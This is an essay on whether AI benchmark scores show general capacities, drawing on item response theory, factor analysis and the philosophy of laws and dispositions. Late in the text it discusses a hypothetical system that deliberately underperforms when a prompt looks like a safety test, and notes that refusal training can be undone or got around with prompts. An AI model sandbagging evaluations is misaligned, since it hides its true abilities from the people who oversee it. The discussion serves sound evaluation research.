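# Whether predictive success on a benchmark shows a general capacity

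## What a capability score is and what it predicts

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly using benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds the condition that a community of researchers must have adopted the set as a shared means of comparison, taking it to represent some task or ability. Each question or task is called an item. Items range from multiple-choice chemistry questions to faults that a system must repair in real software. The simplest score is an average, so a system with 140 correct answers on 200 items scores 70 percent.

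A capability score combines a system's results on many items or benchmarks into one number, either by averaging or by fitting a statistical model. For example, the research organization Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. Such scores often predict well, in that a system with a high score on some benchmarks usually does well on others. It is less clear whether this predictive success shows that the scores measure a general capacity, meaning a stable property of the system that would produce success across a stated range of tasks, including tasks not yet tried. A score can also predict well because it summarizes a pattern in the results collected so far, and that pattern need not hold in cases nobody has observed.

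### Average scores and contamination

A benchmark average describes only the system's performance on the items in the benchmark. Using it to estimate performance on further items of the same kind requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three that suffice: the system is independent of the test items, the items are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. One can calculate whether there are enough items. For example, if a system's true success rate is 70 percent, chance in the choice of 200 items typically moves its average by about 3 points up or down. However, there is no direct test of whether the items are independent draws from one source.

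Independence between system and items is particularly hard to ensure for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them on enormous quantities of text from the web, where benchmarks also appear. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. Scrapers pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the items. Developers also fine-tune systems (train them further on a smaller set of examples) with question sets that resemble the benchmark, and some include the items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. A filter that removes exact copies will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*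 (2026), even restricted items can reach training data indirectly, for instance when one system learns from another's outputs.

Some researchers use the word more broadly. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training on other questions from the same source as the test. This blurs a useful distinction, because a student who has practiced on past papers has learned something that may carry over to the exam, whereas one who has seen the exam paper may have learned only the answers.

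*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that indicates how much contamination can raise scores. It compared copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on different material. A copy trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.47 percent across six benchmarks. Another copy, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.27 percent. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, this contaminated copy scored 44.49 percent, while a copy trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples scored 37.50 percent. On another benchmark, AMC23, the contaminated copy scored no higher than the copy trained on 15,000 examples. Because the gain varies between benchmarks, subtracting a constant from every score would not correct for contamination.

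A benchmark can also lose its value without any leak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many people spend years trying to improve on one benchmark, they keep the methods that suit it.

### The Rasch model

An average treats all items as equally hard. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, drops that assumption. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each system one number for ability, θ (theta), and each item one number for difficulty, b:

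P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The probability of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and it is 0.5 when the two are equal. For a system with ability θ = 1 and an item with difficulty b = 0, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. For the same system on an item with b = 2, the gap is −1, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability falls to 1/3.72, or 0.27. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 on any item.

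θ and b are latent variables, quantities that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer. Researchers estimate both from the same table of successes and failures, with a row for each system and a column for each item. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits the model to language models in this way.

Suppose three items are already known to have difficulties 0, 1 and 2. A system with ability θ = 1 should get 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.27 = 1.5 of them right on average. If a system got two right, its estimated ability is about 1.8, because that value of θ raises the expected number to 2.0. *ZPD Detector* (2026) automates the search for θ, which can stop once the predicted and actual numbers of correct answers differ by no more than one. The estimate depends on how many items the system solved, not on which ones, so a system that solved the two hardest items and missed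 the easiest would also get 1.8, even though that pattern is odd.

If the abilities are known, we can estimate each item's difficulty in the same way, by adjusting b until the expected number of systems that solve the item matches the actual number. In practice we know neither the abilities nor the difficulties at first, so the fitting program starts with guesses and adjusts both until the probabilities match the whole table as closely as possible. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the gaps unchanged, so the zero point has to be set by convention.

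In a Rasch model, a "hard" item is one that the tested systems tended to fail. Explaining a failure by the item's difficulty therefore adds little to the record of failures used to estimate that difficulty. These estimates can also hide contamination. If an item's answer had been in the training data of most of the tested systems, its fitted difficulty, b, would be low and the item would look easy.

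The model also assumes that a system with higher ability has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing systems and items as points in a shared space. The probability of success then depends on the distance between the system and the item as well as on ability and difficulty, so one system can do better than another on some items and worse on others.

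### Correlation, principal components and the general factor

Other methods start from scores on whole benchmarks. The table below contains made-up scores, in percent, for four systems on three benchmarks, with a summary number in the last column.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | −2.0 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50 | −1.2 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 | 1.4 |
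| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 1.7 |

Systems that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. A correlation measures the strength of that tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Here the correlation is 0.87 between mathematics and coding, 0.80 between mathematics and reading, and 0.76 between coding and reading. The tendency has exceptions, since A beats B at coding and C beats D at reading, but all three correlations are high.

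Principal component analysis compresses such a table. It first puts the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each benchmark's mean from its scores and dividing by their standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across systems. In the example the weights are 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56, so this first principal component is close to a plain average, and it accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the table. The second component does the same for the remaining variation. It accounts for another 8 percent and mainly reflects the difference between coding and reading scores. Using only the first component replaces three numbers per system with one, with a modest loss of information. The procedure would produce a first component from any table.

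Factor analysis instead starts from a hypothesis about what produces the correlations. It treats each score as the sum of two parts, one that depends on a latent variable common to all the benchmarks and one specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading is how strongly its score depends on the common variable. If there is only one common variable, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for mathematics, 0.91 for coding and 0.84 for reading reproduce the three correlations above, apart from rounding. When a single latent variable accounts for most of the shared variation in a set of scores, it is called the general factor of that set.

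The good fit in this example is not evidence of a general capacity, because three adjustable loadings can usually match three positive correlations. Ten benchmarks would be a better test, because only ten loadings would have to match 45 correlations. Even then, a successful fit would not show what caused the pattern of correlations. The cause could be one mechanism at work in every task, or it could be that the developers with the most computing power and the best data improved many separate skills at once.

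### Five meanings of "predicts"

The claim that a capability score predicts performance can mean at least five things. The examples in this table use system C from the made-up scores.

| Meaning | What the prediction must get right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known scores | Results that went into the fit | C's 60 percent in coding, from a component that already includes it |
| Filling in missing scores | A gap for one system, on a benchmark that other systems have taken | C's coding score, when only A, B and D have taken the coding test |
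| New items from the same source | Results on fresh items of the old kind | C's average on a newly written set of similar coding questions |
| New kinds of task | Results on tasks unlike those in the benchmarks | C's success at planning delivery routes |
| Results after a stated change | What happens when someone alters a named condition | C's coding score after retraining without any text that contains the coding items |

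Success at one of these levels does not imply success at the next. For each case below, we ask which level the evidence supports.

The least demanding test of a capability score is whether it can reproduce known scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a curve like Rasch's to whole benchmarks, giving each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. That about 250 adjustable numbers can summarize more than 1,300 scores so well is informative, but the curve had been fitted to those same scores. The errors also had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the software-repair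 benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while on GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things.

Most of what researchers call benchmark prediction is filling in missing scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides earlier work into two kinds. One estimates a system's score on a benchmark from a few of the benchmark's items, and the other fills in the empty cells in a table of systems and benchmarks. The method in *Learning More from Less* (2026) is of the first kind. It tests a new system on a small selection of items and uses the share of other systems that solved each item to predict the new system's results on the rest. The other systems have already been tested on those remaining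 items, so the items are new only to the system being evaluated.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted scores on whole benchmarks. They assembled public scores for 84 systems on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3 percent of the table. They repeatedly hid half of a system's known scores and predicted them from the remaining data, with a median error of 4.6 points. That seems close to the best possible with such data, since a different test setup alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. In a stricter trial, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released systems, each from five of its own scores and a table that predated its release. The median error rose only to 4.83 points, though these were still benchmarks with scores from earlier systems. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can show where a system fails and whether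 it may have seen the test data, while an inferred score cannot.

The Rasch model has no estimated b for an item that no system has tried. For new items from the same source, it can at best predict an average, assuming the new items resemble the old. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a test of that assumption on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure and ran existing image classifiers on them. Performance fell by about 11 to 14 percent, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of photographs. Years of tuning to the old set seemed a less likely cause, because the gap was smaller for the more recent and more accurate classifiers. Within this single kind of task, the old scores therefore predicted the order of the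 systems well but their level of performance rather badly.

Claims that a score predicts performance on new kinds of task require a close look at the data behind the prediction. Ho and colleagues relate their capability score to a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete at a given success rate. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they used only the benchmark GPQA Diamond. Time horizons come from a separate body of tasks, but Ho and colleagues fitted the line between the two quantities on about 60 percent of the systems before checking it on the others. They were therefore filling in missing scores with the help of other systems' results on the same tasks. A prediction about a new kind of task would have to be made before any system's results on it were available.

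Results after a stated change can differ from what all the results above would suggest. Image classifiers keep their ranking across several collections of photographs, yet Freiesleben and Zezulka note that small corruptions of the images cause sharp drops in performance. Another example is the training experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the contaminated copy scored 53.27 percent. A copy that had never seen the test items would be expected to score about the same if that figure measured general ability in mathematics and science, and lower if it depended on the leaked answers. The copy without the test items scored 42.47 percent, even though it had 5,000 more ordinary examples to learn from.

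## Regularities, laws and what a claim of capacity adds

Systems that score high in mathematics also tend to score high in coding. This is a regularity, a pattern that holds in the cases observed, whatever the reason. A claim of general capacity also has implications for cases nobody has observed. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what distinguishes generalizations that have such implications from those that don't, and much of their work applies to benchmarks.

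### Accidental and law-like generalizations

The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew the contrast in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with an example about the coins in his pocket. If the pocket held only silver coins on VE Day, then "everything in my pocket on VE Day was silver" is true without exception. But it gives us no reason to think that a copper penny would have been silver if it had been in the pocket. "Copper conducts electricity", by contrast, gives us good reason to think that a copper spoon that has spent years in a drawer would conduct if someone connected it to a battery.

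A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if some condition were different. The generalization about copper supports counterfactuals, unlike the one about the pocket. A law-like generalization also applies to cases that have not occurred and keeps holding when stated conditions change, whereas an accidental generalization is true only because of which cases happened to occur.

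Observing one instance of a law gives us reason to expect others, but observing an instance of an accidental regularity does not. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next piece will too. Learning that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to expect that the other men are, even if they all turn out to be.

Goodman showed that fitting the observations is not enough to make a generalization law-like. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but for an emerald first examined after t, one predicts green and the other blue.

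Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition contains a date. If we take "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, as the basic vocabulary, then "green" is the word whose definition requires a date, since a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. He proposed that we rightly prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions, a property he called entrenchment. This explains why "green" is preferable to "grue", but it helps less with newer terms such as "agentic ability" that have hardly any record of past predictions.

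### Best systems and interventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave one of the best-known accounts of what makes a generalization a law. We could organize the facts about the world, past, present and future, into a deductive system in many ways, taking some statements as axioms and deriving others from them. A system that lists every truth as an axiom is strong, meaning informative, but very complicated, while one whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4 is simple but contains almost no information. On his account, the laws of nature are the generalizations that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength.

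The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* entry illustrates this with spheres of uranium and gold. There may well never have been a mile-wide sphere of either metal, and there may well never be one. For uranium, this is plausibly a law, because quantum theory is a good candidate for the best system and rules out such spheres when combined with facts about uranium. Nothing comparable rules out the gold sphere, so the gold generalization would have to be added as an axiom, which would complicate the system for very little gain.

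Lewis's account must exclude predicates like "grue", since a system stated in contrived vocabulary can look simpler than it is. According to Markus Schrenk's summary in PhilPapers' *Best-Systems Analyses*, the system's statements may therefore mention only natural properties.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward instead asks whether a relation between two quantities is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when someone intervenes on one of them. An intervention changes one quantity and affects the other, if at all, only through that change. A barometer's falling reading is a good predictor of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, so the relation fails under intervention. A metal spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it. That relation holds across a range of interventions but fails once the weight is large enough to deform the spring.

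For Lewis, the status of a generalization depends on the complete pattern of what actually happens, and a generalization is either in the best system or not, whereas Woodward looks to what would happen under interventions and holds that invariance comes in degrees. The rule for a particular spring has exceptions and would appear in no best system, yet Woodward counts it as explaining why the spring stretches as it does. Lewis can accept that the rule supports counterfactuals, but would trace them to deeper laws together with facts about the spring. Conversely, the uranium generalization can be a law for Lewis even though it does not meet Woodward's requirement that an explanatory generalization relate changes in one quantity to changes in another.

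A generalization about a language model is more like the one about the spring, because it concerns a manufactured object, it has exceptions, and nobody expects it to be a law of nature. Woodward's account is therefore more useful here, since it replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the generalization is a law with one an experimenter can investigate: under which changes does the relation between score and success continue to hold?

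### Several descriptions of the same test results

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's problem to benchmarks. Suppose a system does well on a set of legal questions, each supplied with the texts needed to answer it. We could say that the system is good at general legal reasoning, that it is good at answering legal questions when given the relevant text, or that it recognizes patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, but only the first would lead us to expect success if the system were asked to find the current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations.

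More questions written by the same rule may not help to choose among these descriptions, just as a thousand more green emeralds examined before t would not count against "grue". Testing more subject areas does not decide between them either. Good results in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis of a general capability, but as Reynolds points out, they also fit narrower hypotheses, such as that success depends on a familiar format, on overlap with the training data, or on the tasks being short and not involving interaction with a user.

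Hypotheses about benchmark success are easier to test than Goodman's hypotheses about emeralds. The cases that would decide between Goodman's hypotheses lie in the future, so nobody can examine them yet. But someone can write unfamiliar legal requests today and see what happens, provided they have thought of the narrower description.

Reynolds uses "projectibility" to mean whether a particular step from observed to unobserved cases is warranted, and holds that it has no single criterion. Evidence for such a step usually comes from sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying features that might matter, background knowledge about which differences are important, and repeating the test at a new level, such as with another family of systems. The same benchmark result can give good support for predictions about further items written to the same template but hardly any for predictions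 about professional work, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark as a whole projectible or not.

### Supported inferences that do not combine

Claims about capacity often rest on more than one study, and Reynolds argues that support for each step need not add up to support for the whole. The principle in symbols is:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference C₁ followed by C₂. The struck-through arrow means "does not imply".

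The inference can fail because its two steps concern different things. In one of Reynolds's constructed cases, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the text. In a separate study, lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99 percent of invented citations. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the review study counted only invented citations. If the tool fails to find a controlling authority in 20 percent of requests, a fifth of the memos have a serious defect even though both results are true. Reynolds recommends writing down the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, both for the end of one step and for the start of the next. Any mismatch between them needs its own evidence.

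In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each produced hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

Two findings about the same drafts can also both be correct and still give a wrong prediction when combined. Suppose a weaker system produces 90 defects across a set of drafts, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 88 of them. A stronger system produces 10 defects on the same requests, mostly missing authorities, and reviewers catch 2. The overall catch rate is 90 percent. Applying that rate to each system predicts that 9 defects will remain in the weaker system's work and 1 in the stronger system's, but the actual numbers are 2 and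 8. The prediction is wrong because the catch rate depends on which system wrote the drafts.

The same caution applies when general ability is the middle step of an argument. A benchmark may support the claim that a system reasons well, and other evidence may show that good reasoners succeed at some job. If "reasons well" means success on short, self-contained questions in the benchmark study and something else in the job study, the two findings together do not show that the system will succeed at the job.

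### Capacities as dispositions

A capacity has consequences for cases that may never occur. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does.

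On their account, a disposition needs a causal basis, meaning that properties of the object and its surroundings must jointly produce the behavior. It must also come in degrees and be comparable across objects. The need for a causal basis separates a disposition from a mere regularity, but one can identify a disposition without knowing the mechanism. For example, one can establish that a glass breaks above a certain force without understanding the structure of glass, or find the point at which a language model starts to fail at sums without examining its internal workings.

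Voudouris and colleagues express a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

In this expression, v is the behavior of interest, such as giving the correct answer, and π (pi) stands for the properties of the situation that affect it. As in the Rasch model, θ describes the system, but here it can stand for several properties rather than a single number for ability. To measure the disposition, one holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability of v changes. The disposition is a capability if the relevant parts of π are demands, meaning features that make a task harder. It is a propensity if they are incentives, such as a user's stated reasons for a harmful request or a sign that someone is watching.

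On this view, an average score is the wrong kind of thing to be a capability. Voudouris and colleagues compare using one to taking the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight things into it, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some tubes of unknown liquid. If five of the eight react, the tea's temperature is "62.5 percent". That number would tend to rise with the real temperature, but it depends on which objects happened to be available and gives no information about temperatures outside the range they can detect.

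Their alternative has four steps, which they illustrate with arithmetic:

1. Define the subject. A model alone, a model with a calculator, and a model behind a content filter are different systems. A fragile glass remains fragile inside a protective box, but the glass and box together may not be.
2. Propose which features of the situation affect success. For arithmetic these might be the number of digits, the number of steps and how much carrying the sum requires.
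3. Measure those features before testing the system, and without using its results. This avoids the circularity of difficulty estimates that come from the systems' own failures.
4. Vary the features systematically, with repeated trials, and map how the probability of a correct answer changes.

The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several features. It might show that a system is nearly always correct with up to eight digits, and that its accuracy falls steeply beyond that. A researcher can also use it to predict performance at untested levels of demand.

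The proposal depends heavily on the second step, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make mathematical problems hard for language models. Choosing the wrong features could produce a smooth curve that leaves out the ones that matter. Goodman's problem also applies to curves, since results for sums of one to eight digits fit both a system whose performance would keep declining gently and one that would fail completely at nine. Unlike an average, however, the curve gives a definite prediction for nine-digit sums that someone can check.

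### Trying, masks and finks

A failure usually counts against a person's ability only if they tried. Philosophers build this into the conditional analysis of ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* (2010) states it, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The entry also distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability to serve in that situation.

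The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to AI models. In their version, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for sampling the model's outputs. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X rather than something else. Trying in this sense does not require a will.

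They suggest testing this with two kinds of change to the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", and it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would still give the right answer to 23 + 34. But it would also say 57 for 24 + 34, so its right answer is no evidence that it can add. Similarly, a person who identifies forged vases by remembering the label on each one can have a perfect record only on vases they have already seen.

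Harding and Sharadin accept that the test has limits. It cannot distinguish between two capacities that lead to the same behavior in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be no harmless rewording to try.

The same analysis explains why failure can be misleading. An object can have a disposition and not show it under the usual conditions because something, which philosophers call a mask, blocks the effect without removing the disposition. Arsenic is still poisonous when someone swallows it with an antidote. A content filter that intercepts every harmful output is also a mask, because the model behind it can still produce those outputs even though the combined product cannot deliver them.

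In other cases the test itself removes the disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, as long as nothing strikes it. Such dispositions are called finkish, after the "electro-fink", a device imagined by the philosopher C. B. Martin that cuts off the current in a live wire as soon as a conductor touches it.

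Lewis took such cases to refute the simple view that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. On his revised view, a glass is fragile because it has some property, the causal basis of its fragility, that would combine with a blow to break the glass if the glass kept that property for long enough after being struck.

Conversely, an object may lack a disposition and acquire it when tested. Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when touched. A test that includes worked examples in the prompt may have a comparable effect if a system picks up a new method from them. Its success would then show that it can learn the method from a few examples, not that it had the method before the test.

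The most important case for interpreting low scores is a system that holds back. Suppose a system can write working attack code but gives poor answers whenever the prompt looks like a safety test. Its low score accurately records its performance but understates its ability. A low score alone could mean that the system lacks the capacity, that something is masking the capacity, or that the system is not trying. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, we can distinguish these by keeping the task demands fixed and changing the incentives. If performance then rises, the earlier failures did not come from a lack of capability. If it does not, incapacity becomes more likely, though the right incentive may not have been tried.

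Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to the object. Some say that if a permanent internal feature prevents a thing from behaving in some way, the thing lacks the disposition to behave that way. This bears on models trained with human ratings to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think such training mostly leaves the ability in place and reduces how often the model tries. They note that the training changes the model relatively little, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. They are less sure about a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it is tempting to say that the ability is gone.

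### Whether useful prediction needs a capacity

To an instrumentalist, a theory or a score is a tool for making predictions and need not correspond to anything in the system. On this view, most of the discussion so far is irrelevant. Sailors successfully used barometers to predict the weather without believing that the needle caused it. If a capability score predicts results on other benchmarks to within a few points, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos found for their table of public scores, an instrumentalist needs nothing more from it.

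Reynolds accepts that a score can predict a particular outcome without measuring any single capability. A law firm deciding whether to use an AI research tool can collect a sample of its own requests, have lawyers review the drafts, and count the defects in the final memos. It can make that decision without settling whether the model has a general capacity for legal reasoning. This direct evidence is probably better than any inference from a benchmark.

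The difficulty is knowing when to stop relying on the score. A sailor who knows that a barometer's needle responds to air pressure also knows not to trust it in a pressurized cabin, but someone who has only a record of past readings and storms does not know this. An instrumentalist can reply that one should watch the errors and refit the model when they grow. This is reasonable when errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, but much less satisfactory when the first error is an accident or when we are asking about systems and tasks that do not exist yet.

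The instrumentalist might also record predictions about changed conditions, such as that the score predicts success on these tasks, still predicts it after one change, and fails to predict it after another. This would leave little disagreement with the dispositional account, which treats a capacity as largely a matter of what the system would do under various conditions and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The two sides would still disagree about whether the system must have a causal basis that explains why the predictions are correct. For testing, the practical difference is that claiming a capacity commits one to success continuing under some stated changes, whereas claiming that the score is a useful predictor need not.

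### Two systems that add

A constructed example shows how systems with the same score can differ. System A adds numbers column by column, as children learn to do at school. It handles each column correctly, including any carrying, with a probability of 98.5 percent, and errors in different columns are independent. Its chance of getting an n-digit sum right is therefore 0.985 multiplied by itself n times:

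P(correct) = 0.985ⁿ

On average, A gets 97.0 percent of two-digit sums and 95.6 percent of three-digit sums right, which gives an average score of 96.3 percent on a test with equal numbers of each.

System B also scores 96.3 percent, but it does not add. It has stored the answers to 96.3 percent of the items, spread evenly over the two lengths, and guesses the rest. A Rasch model fitted to the results would give both systems the same ability estimate, because they answered the same number of items correctly.

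Scoring the two lengths separately helps very little in telling A from B. A should score about 1.4 points higher on the two-digit sums than on the others, and B should score the same on both. But with 1,000 items of each length, chance typically moves the difference between A's two scores by about 0.8 points.

A third system, C, follows the same procedure as A but stops after three columns. The table shows each system's scores on the original test and after two changes.

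| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test (two and three digits) | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| New sums with two and three digits | 96.3% | almost 0% | 96.3% |
| Sums with six digits | 91.3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Six-digit sums reveal that B relies on stored answers, because there are too many such sums to store. A system could store the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so a list of a billion answers would cover roughly 0.1 percent of them.

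C is the counterpart of "grue" in this example, because "it can add" and "it can add numbers with up to three digits" fit all the results in the first two rows equally well. New sums of the lengths already tested rule out B's stored answers as an explanation but do not distinguish A from C. Failure at six digits does not show that a system memorized the test, since C also fails there and has memorized nothing.

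The formula for A has the form that Voudouris and colleagues ask for. The demand π is the number of digits, which anyone can count before running the test, and θ is the success rate per column. The formula also gives a numerical prediction. A score of 60 percent on six-digit sums would be far better than B could achieve, but it would still count against the hypothesis that the system works column by column with a 98.5 percent success rate on each.

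### What makes a test counterfactual

The example suggests that a counterfactual test should change a condition named in advance, hold the rest fixed as far as possible, and check a prediction on which the capacity claim and a rival explanation disagree. If both predict the same result, the outcome cannot favor either one, however large the test is. Naming the condition in advance matters because, after a failure, researchers can nearly always blame some difference between the old items and the new ones.

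It is hard to change one feature of a task while holding the rest fixed. Six-digit sums have more columns than shorter ones, but they also give the system more text to read. A failure might come from misreading the numbers, so a careful tester would also ask the system to copy six-digit numbers without adding them.

Such a test can change five things. The mildest change is to the surface of the items, for instance writing "the total of forty-seven and thirty-eight" instead of "47 + 38". A system that adds should score about the same, while one that matches stored text should do worse. This checks whether the original score depended on wording or on particular numbers, but a system with quite a narrow skill can still pass.

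A test can also change the rules of the task. In base eight, where each column counts up to seven before carrying, 27 + 34 is 63 instead of 61. A system that can apply carrying to a new rule should answer correctly, but one that has only practiced the usual rule may not. System A could fail this test and still be able to add in the ordinary sense, so the test addresses a broader claim than the one the original test supports.

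Raising the level of demand makes the same task harder along a scale fixed beforehand, as with the six-digit sums. This is the change that exposes C. It is informative only if the capacity claim includes a prediction of how much performance should decline, because we should expect some decline even from a system that has the capacity.

The remaining two changes leave the items as they are. One is to the system's training, and it means comparing systems whose training differed in one respect, such as whether it contained the test items. Retraining without the test would make B's score collapse, but not A's. The experiment with contaminated and uncontaminated copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to this design. Such a comparison is often the most direct way to examine contamination, but it requires control over training, which few people other than the developers have.

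Changing the population of systems tests a claim about the score itself. Suppose every system tested so far adds column by column, with success rates per column ranging from 90 to 99 percent across systems. Their scores would then range from about 77 to 97.5 percent on the original test and from about 53 to 94 percent on six-digit sums, and the original score would predict the six-digit score very accurately. If B is then added to the group, this relation predicts that it will get 91.3 percent of six-digit sums right, but it gets almost none right. The relation held because of which systems happened to be in the group, much as everything in Goodman's pocket was silver because of which coins happened to be there.

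Researchers often use a less demanding test of generalization, in which they divide a set of items at random, use one part for training or fitting, and test on the rest. This test rules out the explanation that success depended on having seen the particular items in the training part. But the held-out items have the same source, format and range of difficulty as the others, so any rival explanation that relies on those features predicts the same result as the capacity claim. C would pass on every random split of the two- and three-digit sums. B would too if the whole set had been on the web in one file when its developers collected the training data, because its stored answers would cover both parts about equally.

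The choice of held-out data depends on the claim. Reynolds recommends holding out whole templates to support a claim about new templates, whole families of systems for a claim about new systems, and later periods for a claim about the future. Running one system many times gives a more precise estimate for that system but no information about other systems. To test a claim that a system can add numbers of any length, the tester would exclude some lengths from the training data and test on those.

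## The general factor in human test scores

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what a pattern of test scores reveals about the people who took the tests. The argument began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. He compared their school results, or other people's impressions of their intelligence, with their ability to tell apart similar tones, shades and weights. These are the correlations he found at one preparatory school:

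| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

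All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. They also shrink fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this a hierarchy, and a single general factor would produce it. Each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor, so dividing the Classics column by the French column should give the same ratio in every row. The ratios are 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music.

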